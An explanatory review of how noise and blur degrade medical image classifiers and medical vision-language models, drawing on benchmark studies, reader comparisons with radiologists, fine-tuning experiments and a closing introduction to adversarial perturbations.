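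Other results at moderate strengths look more like the brain tumour study than the scaphoid one. The mammography network lost only one to three points of sensitivity and specificity at σ = 0.10. *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis* reports a clean accuracy of 96.7%. On images of COVID-19, monkeypox and breast cancer, accuracy was 94.8% to 96.2% at σ = 0.1 and 88.9% to 91.2% at σ = 0.3. The malaria networks are closer to the scaphoid classifier, since even the best lost four points at about five grey levels. Malaria parasites are small, which fits the feature-size explanation, but these studies weren't designed to test it.

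### When blur is worse and when noise is

Retinal photographs offer the best test of whether the loss of accuracy depends on the network. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared nine classifiers that grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes, on a five-step scale. All nine use the same small vision transformer to extract features, but some differ in how they turn those features into a grade. The researchers tested each classifier on photographs from three datasets left out of its training, first unaltered and then with blur, noise or half the resolution.

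The score is the quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct grades and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The penalty for an error is the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing grades 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as confusing neighbouring grades. The named methods in the table are earlier techniques meant to help a classifier handle unfamiliar images. The rows run from the smallest to the largest loss at half resolution.

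| Version | Clean kappa | Lost at half resolution | Lost to blur | Lost to noise | Worse fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.036 | Noise |
| MixStyle | 0.657 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.050 | Noise |
| DECO | 0.656 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.072 | Noise |
| SAGM | 0.660 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.047 | About equal |
| VREx | 0.673 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.068 | Noise |
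| Ordinary training | 0.648 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.065 | Noise |
| AdvBlur | 0.646 | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.050 | Blur |
| Zhang and colleagues' method without simulated faults | 0.690 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.056 | Blur |
| EvidOrd | 0.650 | 0.093 | 0.099 | 0.089 | Blur |

The photographs, the faults and the underlying transformer are the same in every row, yet noise is worse for five versions, blur is worse for three, and one is about equal. Some of this variation may come from the parts built on top of the transformer, which differ between rows. But training alone can also determine which fault does more harm. The two versions of Zhang and colleagues' own method have the same architecture, but noise is worse for the one trained on simulated faults, while blur is worse for the other. The loss from blur varies more across versions, from 0.004 to 0.099, than the loss from noise, which ranges from 0.036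 to 0.089. Blur is worse for the three versions that lose most at half resolution, and noise is worse for the three that lose least. This is partly expected, because halving the resolution also blurs the image. Still, a developer who finds that a classifier does just as well at half resolution can probably worry less about mild blur and more about noise.

Mild blur can have little effect on the grading of retinal photographs. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel lowered the accuracy of retinopathy grading from 84.2% to 83.1%. Sharpening the photographs lowered it slightly more, to 82.5%. Blur with the same σ lowered the scaphoid classifier's accuracy by nearly eight points. For skin photographs and CT, separate figures for noise and blur are harder to find, because MedMNIST-C covers both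 but averages its results for each fault over many kinds of image.

Blur is most likely to be the worse fault when a classifier depends on detail a few pixels wide, as the scaphoid network does, and both faults change the image by a similar amount. Noise is likely to be worse for a classifier that loses little accuracy at half resolution. Noise can also become more harmful than blur at high strengths, because the scaphoid network's loss from blur had levelled off by σ = 3 while its loss from noise was still accelerating. In a particular clinic, though, the more harmful fault may be the one that the equipment produces more often, which is usually blur for a slide scanner and noise for a low-dose X-ray system.

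## Why do noise and blur mislead a network, and would a doctor make the same errors?

Noise and blur mostly degrade fine detail, which many networks depend on more than doctors do. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared how ten radiologists and five networks read the same blurred mammograms. Blur made the networks worse on masses and similar lesions but barely affected the radiologists, while on tiny calcium deposits it made both worse.

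### Coarse and fine detail

The Fourier transform breaks any image down into striped patterns of different widths and directions that add up to the original. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and carry coarse shapes, such as the outline of a lung. Narrow stripes have a high spatial frequency and carry edges and texture, including hairline cracks. The power at each frequency is the squared strength of its stripes.

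Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that small photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is "white": it has equal power at all frequencies on average, so it obscures the image's high frequencies first. In ordinary photographs, power falls roughly as 1/ν², where ν is the spatial frequency, and it falls faster in smoother images. The table gives the stripe width at which noise and image have equal power, for a 224-pixel image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 40 grey levels. For narrower stripes, the noise is stronger than the image.

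| Noise σ (grey levels) | Width of one light-dark cycle, if power falls as 1/ν² | Width, if power falls as 1/ν³ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Image stronger at every width | 3.6 pixels |
| 20 | 2.9 pixels | 7.9 pixels |
| 46 | 6.6 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 97 | 14 pixels | 23 pixels |

The strongest noise in the scaphoid study had a σ of 6. It would do little harm in a typical photograph, but in a smooth image it would outweigh detail less than about four pixels wide. Some of that detail may still be recoverable, because a long crack crosses many pixels and averaging along it reduces the noise.

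Blur multiplies contrast by a fraction, rather than adding to the image as noise does. For stripes with a four-pixel cycle, Gaussian blur with a σ of 1 pixel leaves 29% of the contrast, and a σ of 2 leaves 0.7%. At a σ of 2, a contrast of 60 grey levels would fall to less than half a level, and rounding to whole numbers would mostly erase it. Stronger blur has almost nothing left to remove at that scale, which may be why the scaphoid network's losses levelled off.

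*M3-Score* (2026) compared noise and blur on 500 brain MRI images at about the same pixel error, a PSNR of 28 decibels. Measured by α-precision, roughly 38% of the noisy images still fell within the normal range of real scans, compared with fewer than 1% of the blurred ones. The paper attributes this to blur removing fine texture, while noise leaves some of it in place. α-precision measures only the images, so a classifier might still diagnose many of the blurred ones correctly.

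### Do networks use the fine detail?

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. When only high frequencies were left, people could barely see the pictures, yet a network classified over 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%. A network can therefore score well on clean images by using detail that people hardly see, and ordinary training does not penalize this.

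They then added striped patterns to test images, one at a time and all with the same L2 norm. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the widest stripes. Filtering out fine detail before the images reached a network improved its performance on noise and blur but worsened it on fog and altered contrast. This is good evidence that reliance on high frequencies causes some of the failures.

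Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same power spectrum as simulated fog. Its accuracy on the strongest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Two faults with the same spectrum can look very different, because the spectrum doesn't record how the stripes line up to form objects.

The frequencies a model is sensitive to also depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, as Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. This fits the retinal results in the previous section, where changing only the training determined whether blur or noise did more harm.

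In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays by the shape of their frequency spectrum. The classifier's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of sick and healthy patients, sometimes almost twice as much. The balance between coarse and fine detail mattered more than total power. But X-rays with similar spectra may also share a scanner or hospital, so this doesn't prove that the spectrum itself caused the errors.

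If noise misleads a classifier by corrupting fine detail, shrinking the image should protect a classifier that doesn't need that detail. Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated dose cuts of 50% and 75% on full-size chest X-rays, then shrank them for networks that each detected one of seven findings. The AUC changed by an average of 0.005 for images of 254 × 305 pixels and 0.002 for images half as wide. The largest change was 0.014. Shrinking the images probably removed much of the noise by averaging pixels, but the noise was slight to begin with. Even after the 75% cut, the typical error was only about 1.3 grey levels on an 8-bit scale, judging by the reported PSNR.

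### From the first filter to the diagnosis

The first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters to the image, many of which respond to edges or lines. One such filter might subtract a pixel's value from the average of its left and right neighbours. The result is high on a thin dark line and zero on an even surface. Most networks then set negative values to zero. This filter gives the following responses on the cracked row of pixels from the first section.

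| Version of the row | Response at the crack | Strongest response elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 0 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 58 | 18 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 54 | 53 |
| Blur, weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 15 | 0 |
| Blur, weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 10 |

With strong noise, the filter responds almost as strongly to intact bone as to the crack. With the flatter blur, it doesn't respond at the crack and responds only weakly beside it. Later layers receive only these responses, not the original pixels.

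Many convolutional networks then rescale each filter's responses by batch normalisation:

x̂ = (x − m)/s

Here x is a filter's response, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses. During training, the software computes m and s from each batch of images. It also stores running averages of both, which the finished network uses for every new image.

These stored values no longer fit when the images change. Suppose the filter's responses to clean images, before negative values are set to zero, have a standard deviation of 20. Noise with σ = 30 adds a spread of about 37, which brings the total to √(20² + 37²) ≈ 42. Dividing by the stored 20 gives later layers inputs with a spread of 2.1, although they were trained on a spread of 1. If blur instead reduced the spread of the responses to 5, the inputs would have a spread of only 0.25.

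Researchers can test this step by recomputing m and s from corrupted images, without labels or retraining. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020), this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Corruptions that shifted the statistics further also tended to cause more errors.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give results for each fault in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. They used a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10-C at severity level 3 and computed the new statistics from 32 images. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on the fault itself.

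| Fault | Stored statistics | New statistics | Trained on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Shot noise | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.1% | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |

For Gaussian noise, new statistics close about half of the gap between the ordinary network and the one trained on noise. They don't appear to help with defocus, but this is a weak test because defocus at level 3 is very mild on such tiny images. The brightness row also shows that using statistics from only 32 images can lower this network's score by about eight points, which could hide a real gain on defocus.

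The mismatch matters most in the early layers. A ResNet-50 on the same benchmark averaged 74.0% across all the corruptions with stored statistics. Using new statistics in only the first third of its layers raised the score to 83.7%, while using them in only the last third raised it to 74.5%. The mismatch also matters more as the corruption becomes more severe. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports a gain of 4 points at severity level 1 and 25 points at level 5, although its method, TENT, adjusts some of the network's parameters as well as the statistics.

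Direct tests on medical images are scarcer. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) names mismatched statistics as one likely reason why altering test images hurt medical classifiers. In the MedMNIST-C results, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which use batch normalisation, lost more balanced accuracy than AlexNet, VGG16 and ViT-B, whose standard forms don't. This is consistent with the same explanation, but only suggestive, because the networks differ in many other ways. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics no longer helped a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, so the mismatch isn't inevitable even with batch normalisation.

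### Why the scores drift

The final layer computes a score for each class by multiplying the features from earlier layers by learned weights and adding a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that features in the later layers tend to shrink as images become less like the training data. The constants then largely determine the output, which approaches the best prediction possible without the image, usually the class frequencies in the training set. If 30% of the training X-rays showed a fracture, the predicted probability of fracture would drift towards 30% for every patient, and with a threshold of 50% the network would classify them all as intact.

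They observed this tendency across eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, but it doesn't explain every drift. In the cervix study, the network apparently drifted towards the rarer class, "not treatable". A fault can also make images resemble a particular class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports that random black and white pixels pull handwritten digits towards "8", and rotation pulls them towards "2". The same fault can favour different classes in different datasets, which may be why blur caused false alarms in the scaphoid study and missed tumours in the prostate study.

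Noise can also break up the groups that a network forms before its final layer. In *HOLE* (2025), a vision transformer's features for clean CIFAR-10 images formed 33 clusters. Under the strongest Gaussian noise they formed 128, and accuracy fell as each class split into fragments.

### Lost information and model failure

A classifier can fail on a blurred image because the image no longer contains the diagnosis, or because the model can't use what remains. Let B be the best accuracy that any reader could achieve on the clean images and G the gap between B and the model's accuracy. Let B′ and G′ be the same quantities for the corrupted images. Then

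accuracy lost = (B − B′) + (G′ − G)

Suppose noise or blur lowers the best possible accuracy from 95% to 85%, and the model's accuracy from 92% to 72%. Ten of the model's 20 lost points reflect information lost from the image. The other ten are a robustness failure, because the model's gap from the best possible accuracy has grown from 3 points to 13. No change to the model could recover the first ten points from the same image, so the patient would need a new image or another test.

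Nobody can measure B′ directly, but any reader's accuracy sets a minimum for it. If radiologists correctly diagnose 85% of the blurred images, B′ must be at least 85%, and a model that scores 72% is missing information that is still there. If radiologists fail, the information isn't necessarily lost, because a better model might still read the images. But if a network retrained on corrupted images also fails, lost information becomes the more likely explanation.

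Zhang and colleagues trained their retinal method on simulated faults, which removed nearly all of its performance loss under blur. Most of the information the network needed must therefore still have been in the blurred photographs, a conclusion that doesn't require testing human readers.

### Radiologists and networks on the same mammograms

Makino and colleagues used both checks. They applied nine strengths of Gaussian blur, from none to severe, to 720 screening exams covering 1,440 breasts, 62 of them with cancer. Each radiologist read every exam once, at a randomly chosen strength, so nobody could remember a sharper copy. The five networks processed every exam at every strength. A statistical model separated the effect of blur from the difficulty of each case and the habits of each reader.

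| Type of lesion | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost no effect | Worse at separating cancer from non-cancer | About as good as on sharp images |
| Microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | Worse | Worse | Still worse, especially at severe blur |

For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, the results from the radiologists and the retrained networks show that the degraded images still contained the diagnostic information, so the ordinary networks' drop in performance was a robustness failure. For microcalcifications, at least part of the drop probably came from missing information. But the retrained networks' performance fell less than the radiologists' there too, so a doctor's performance isn't always the limit of what an image contains. The study also doesn't show whether radiologists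 and networks misread the same patients, and two readers with equal accuracy can make entirely different mistakes.

Pooling the two types of lesion would have hidden the difference, because radiologists and networks then seemed about equally sensitive to blur.

Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas in 120 exams to help locate the detail that the networks were using. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Makino and colleagues had suggested in the study's 2020 preprint that networks rely on the borders of lesions and radiologists on the bright interiors. This result fits poorly with that explanation, because a lesion's border should mostly lie inside the marked area or close to it.

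The radiologists made only about 33 readings of malignant soft tissue lesions at each blur strength, because ten readers and about 30 such lesions were spread over nine strengths. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect. The radiologists may also have been at a disadvantage because they had no chance to practise on blurred images. For this reason, Makino and colleagues compared each group with its own performance on sharp images. Their conclusions didn't change when they excluded blur too faint for people to see.

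### Newer comparisons

Recent reader studies offer less direct evidence. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, two radiologists looked for tubes and other devices on 377 chest X-rays. One rated only 68% of the images as adequate and the other 76%, yet both detected breathing tubes with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. The best of three general-purpose AI models reached 0.84. The results aren't broken down by image quality, so the models might have done just as badly on good images.

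*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) masked parts of chest X-rays to remove information. Two readers agreed on 81% of the original images, 69% of those with the target area masked and 85% of those with only a corner masked. This kind of check is also useful for models because, as the paper's title suggests, a model can sometimes answer without the image, and such a model would look robust to any amount of blur.

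Comparisons under noise are harder to find. Erenstein and colleagues did not test human readers on their simulated low-dose X-rays. For CT, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that large dose cuts can make small, faint lesions harder to see even when overall noise measurements look good. It recommends tests on specific diagnostic tasks, using either several readers or mathematical models of a reader.

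The gap between people and machines in recognizing distorted everyday photographs has largely closed. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best models match or beat human observers, whereas people were far ahead in studies from 2018 to 2020. Changes in training can make networks much more robust even without adding a new kind of fault to the data. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on images that imitate how human vision develops from infancy, and the networks were nearly as robust to Gaussian blur as 20 human participants. The mammography networks that Makino and colleagues tested date from 2020 or earlier, so their weakness on soft tissue lesions may not carry over to current models.

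## Are large pretrained medical models more robust?

Many current medical models start from a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on a broad collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. The collection can be general, such as photographs from the web, or medical, such as scans from many hospitals. A bigger and more varied collection should contain more noisy and blurred images, so developers hope that a model trained on it will rely on features that survive those faults. Tests so far only partly support this. Large models still lose accuracy, and how developers adapt a model seems to matter at least as much as its pretraining.

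Many of these tests use vision-language models, which handle both images and text. CLIP and its medical descendants convert an image and a caption into separate lists of numbers, and are trained to make the lists similar when the caption fits the image. They classify a blood cell by comparing its image with a phrase for each cell type and picking the closest match. Other vision-language models, such as Gemini and MedGemma, write an answer to a question about an image. Both kinds can work zero-shot, without training on labelled examples of the task.

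Large-scale pretraining may not make medical models more robust to noise and blur. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images, but its descendant BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million figures from biomedical articles, and researchers presumably publish their clearer images.

### Answering questions about degraded images

For the MedFM-Robust benchmark, Cui and colleagues simulated 40 image corruptions, 12 of them general and 28 each specific to one of eight types of imaging. They tested five vision-language models zero-shot on medical questions. Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on corrupted ones. MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost only 3.1 points. Motion blur and Gaussian blur reduced accuracy the most, by about 8 points each.

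A larger test found no advantage for medical models, although these results suggest that medical training makes a model robust. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models on 24,894 question-image pairs. Three radiologists chose two strengths for each image fault, one that left the diagnostic features intact and one that made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Averaged over five categories of fault, medical models and commercial general-purpose models both lost 3.6 points, and open general-purpose models lost 3.7. Noise and blur each lowered scores by about 3 points.

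| Model | Accuracy with noise | Points lost to noise | Points lost to blur or low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.2% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.9% | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| MedGemma (27 billion parameters) | 47.4% | 5.1 | 2.3 |

The losses are averages over both strengths, and most models lost far more at the higher one. Because the radiologists discarded questions that the fault had made unanswerable, the remaining losses mostly reflect poor robustness rather than information missing from the images.

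Gemini-2.5-Flash started from almost the same clean accuracy in both studies (66.9% on the images that Liu and colleagues later made noisy), but it lost 36 points in Cui and colleagues' test and about 2 in Liu and colleagues'. Cui and colleagues used some stronger faults, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini lost only about 6 points in their test. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, because even if the two remaining models had lost nothing, the five losses would average 9 points, more than the 8 reported for the most harmful faults. Their ranking of faults may exclude Gemini or cover different fault strengths.

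Refusals are another possible cause. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, counted refusals as wrong answers and found that GPT-4o refused more often when asked for step-by-step reasoning. If an image artefact makes a model refuse more often, the model's measured accuracy falls even when it can still read the image. The 36-point loss needs replication before anyone treats it as a property of Gemini.

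Liu and colleagues also asked the models each question ten times and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. On degraded images, accuracy fell but consistency stayed inappropriately high, so repeating a question is a poor way to detect errors caused by degraded images. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the exact drops in accuracy may not apply to current ones.

### Small losses from low scores

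MedGemma's small loss of accuracy in MedFM-Robust is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because its accuracy was already poor and had little room to fall. Cheng and colleagues tested it on sets of 100 healthy and 100 diseased patients, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, and it classified most cases as normal even on clean images.

A model can look robust to noise on one task and fragile on another. BiomedCLIP classified 76.0% of clean chest X-rays correctly, but only 46.6% after Cheng and colleagues added noise weak enough to leave the images interpretable. On brain MRI, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.1% with weak noise.

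*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tests five models on MedMNIST-C and a new benchmark, MediMeta-C, which applies seven corruptions at five severity levels to five kinds of medical image. In one extreme example, CLIP classified blood cells with 17.8% accuracy on clean images and 17.6% with Gaussian noise. Random guessing among the eight cell types would get 12.5%, so CLIP could lose only about 5 points before reaching that level.

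Another of the models, UniMedCLIP, scored exactly 73.08% (114 of 156 images) on breast ultrasound, both on clean images and under every corruption, probably because it gave every patient the same answer. Its corruption error was still the lowest of the five models. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), a study of software that matches X-rays to written reports, similarly reports that some models appeared to improve at certain levels of blur, and calls these gains spurious. Gaussian noise was the most damaging corruption in that study, even when mild.

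Imam and colleagues also developed RobustMedCLIP by adapting BiomedCLIP with a small number of clean medical images. The table gives its accuracy on MediMeta-C, averaged over the five severity levels. The benchmark has no defocus blur, so the table shows motion blur and zoom blur instead.

| Images | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 80.1% | 32.3% | 44.0% | 64.1% |
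| Chest X-rays | 60.9% | 43.0% | 59.1% | 63.2% |
| Retinal OCT | 67.7% | 63.5% | 54.8% | 42.9% |
| Mammograms | 60.7% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| Fundus photographs | 79.4% | 76.5% | 78.8% | 73.5% |

The mammogram and fundus rows are weak evidence about robustness, even though the mammogram row looks perfectly robust. Always choosing the more common label would score 60.4% on the mammograms and 79.1% on the fundus photographs. On clean images, RobustMedCLIP beat this strategy by one mammogram and two fundus photographs. UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% on every version of the mammogram set, apparently by always choosing the rarer label.

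In the three informative rows, noise reduced performance more than either blur for blood cells and chest X-rays, but less than either blur for OCT. OCT images already contain speckle, which may have made the model less sensitive to added noise.

Noise lowered RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on blood cell images by 48 points and barely lowered CLIP's, but RobustMedCLIP still classified nearly twice as many noisy images correctly. A fair comparison has to report accuracy on corrupted images as well as the drop in accuracy, along with the score for guessing or always giving the most common answer.

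### Light and full fine-tuning

Developers can adapt a foundation model by continuing to train all its parameters, called full fine-tuning, or by training only a few. The most common light method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained parameters and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the network's matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + AB

where A is a tall, thin matrix and B is a short, wide one. For a W of 768 × 768, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts 24,576, or about 4% as many.

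Cui and colleagues found that two segmentation foundation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, were less robust after light fine-tuning with LoRA than after full fine-tuning. They adapted the models to outline structures such as skin lesions and brain tumours, and scored each outline by its intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the area covered by either. Across both models, simulated faults lowered the IoU by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. LoRA might have been expected to preserve more of any robustness gained in pretraining, because it changes less of the model.

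Most of that difference comes from SAM-Med2D. Under the general faults, which include noise and blur, it lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning, and on three of the five datasets (skin, brain and bowel) it lost less with LoRA.

The LoRA models may also have been undertrained, since their IoU was lower on clean images too, at 0.628 against 0.826 for SAM-Med2D on bowel images. Cui and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method. This rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and LoRA often needs a higher one. *MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001 for the light methods and 0.0001 for full fine-tuning. It adapted three general foundation models to the 12 MedMNIST+ datasets using clean images, then applied a random corruption from MedMNIST-C to each test image. The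 table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Pretrained model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.2 | 7.7 | 14.8 |
| DINO | 6.1 | 7.1 | 19.9 |
| DINOv3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 29.9 |

LoRA was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning for two of the three models, and more accurate on clean images for all three. AdaptFormer, which also trains few parameters, did far worse, so training few parameters does not by itself make a model more or less robust. The robustness results are averaged over all the corruptions in MedMNIST-C, and results for noise or blur alone could differ.

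Cui and colleagues also attribute large losses in visual grounding, where a model has to draw a box around a finding, to fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with LoRA, MedGemma's accuracy was 65.4% on clean images and 22.3% on altered ones. Gaussian noise caused a loss of 32.6 points, almost as much as compression, which caused the largest loss at 32.9. But they tested grounding with LoRA and question answering without fine-tuning, so their comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the task. Grounding may be harder on poor images because the box must closely overlap the correct one, whereas a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from a coarse impression.

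The amount of adaptation data also matters. Imam and colleagues trained RobustMedCLIP, which also uses LoRA, on 1%, 3%, 7% or 10% of the available clean images. On blood cells, going from 1% to 10% raised accuracy from 46.4% to 80.1% on clean images but only from 31.2% to 42.7% on corrupted ones. Between 7% and 10%, accuracy rose by almost 7 points on clean images and fell by 2 on corrupted ones. Imam and colleagues argue that the variety of image types matters more than the number of images, but this experiment varied only the number.

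### Pretraining data and architecture

The choice of pretrained model made little difference in the study by Doerrich and colleagues. With LoRA, the losses for CLIP, DINO and DINOv3 were within about a point of each other, even though CLIP was trained on images with captions and the other two on images alone.

Mielcarz and colleagues found much larger differences among five foundation models for 3D scans. They added seven kinds of fault to brain MRI scans of 95 patients in Nigeria and compared each model's internal features before and after. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is close to 1 if the features keep the patients in the same arrangement relative to one another, and lower if the fault rearranges them.

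| Model | Pretraining data | Type of network | Response to Rician noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million brain and head scans | Transformer | Fairly stable under both |
| 3DINO | 100,000 scans of many organs | Transformer | Stable under both |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain scans | Convolutional | Sensitive to noise |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain scans | Transformer | Sensitive to both |
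| BrainFM | 7,800 brain scans | Convolutional | Sensitive to both |

Mielcarz and colleagues conclude that neither a large training set nor specialising in the brain guarantees robustness. 3DINO was the most stable model overall, although NeuroVFM was trained on about 50 times as much data. However, NeuroVFM was most vulnerable to bright spikes in the scanner's raw frequency data. For noise and blur alone, the two models trained on the most data were among the most stable, which is consistent with more data improving robustness. The models also differ in training method and preprocessing, so data size may not be the reason.

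Architecture can't explain the ranking by itself, because 3DINO and BrainIAC are both vision transformers. On MedMNIST-C, the transformer ViT-B lost the least accuracy, but it was compared only with convolutional networks. Imam and colleagues report that a convolutional version of RobustMedCLIP did much worse than the transformer version. But the convolutional version started from a different pretrained model and reached only 16.7% on clean blood-cell images, so it had barely learned the task.

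The MRI study measured only features, and a model's features can change without changing its diagnosis. A separate segmentation model gave some indication of the practical effect. Its outlines changed more under Rician noise than under any other fault except ghosting, and relatively little under blur.

Specialised pretraining did not make PathCLIP robust to Gaussian blur. PathCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on more than 200,000 captioned pathology images. *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested it zero-shot on patches of lung tissue, each either tumour or normal. Accuracy fell from 92.1% on sharp images to 52.4% at the mildest blur and 21.8% at the strongest. Normal tissue made up 21.8% of the patches, so at the strongest blur the model was probably classifying almost every tumour patch as normal.

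On bone tissue, the same blur settings lowered PathCLIP's accuracy only from 69.7% to 59.5%. Image size may explain part of the difference. The bone images were 1,024 pixels wide and PathCLIP takes images 224 pixels wide, so shrinking them would have removed most of the blur if the software applied the blur first. Zheng and colleagues, who didn't test noise, call PathCLIP relatively robust overall but single out blur and low resolution as serious problems.

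Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that the output of newer pathology foundation models can still change when a different scanner images the same tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training on matched scans of the same tissue reduces this sensitivity. A laboratory could also make matched pairs for focus by scanning each slide once in focus and once slightly out of focus.

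## How does accuracy under noise and blur differ from accuracy under adversarial perturbation?

Noise and blur don't depend on the classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation is designed to make a particular classifier fail. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the most harmful change within a size limit, while accuracy under noise and blur is an average over accidental changes. A classifier that loses only a few percentage points of accuracy to visible noise can fall to almost zero under a perturbation too small to see.

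### Average case and worst case

Ford and colleagues define both quantities in terms of a classifier's error set E, which contains every possible image that the classifier gets wrong. They assume that altering an image never changes its correct label. Written as accuracies, the two quantities are

corruption accuracy = P(x′ is outside E)

adversarial accuracy = P(the distance from x to E is greater than ε)

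Here x is a random clean test image, x′ is a randomly corrupted one, and ε limits the size of the perturbation. Suppose a classifier correctly reads 999 of every 1,000 altered copies of an X-ray within that limit. Its average accuracy on that X-ray is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker needs only one copy that it misreads.

The limit usually applies to the L∞ or L2 size of the change. An L∞ limit of 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale allows every pixel to change by up to one grey level.

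Nobody can check every image within the limit, so researchers search for errors, usually with the same calculus that trains the network. In training, software works out how the error, or loss, L changes with each parameter. In an attack, the parameters stay fixed and the software works out how L changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every pixel by the full limit in whichever direction increases the loss:

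x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and returns any pixel that has exceeded the perturbation limit to that limit. Both attacks are white-box, meaning they need access to the model's parameters. They can miss errors that exist, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the published accuracy.

A simple classifier illustrates why tiny adversarial changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of either +w or −w and adds up the results. An attacker who changes every value by one grey level, always in the harmful direction, moves the score by nw. Random changes of one grey level mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √n × w. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has n = 150,528 values, the attack therefore moves the score about √n = 388 times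 as far as random changes typically do.

### The distance to the nearest error

An image with n values is a point in a space with n dimensions. For a linear classifier, like the one above, the errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error. That movement is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Solving for d gives

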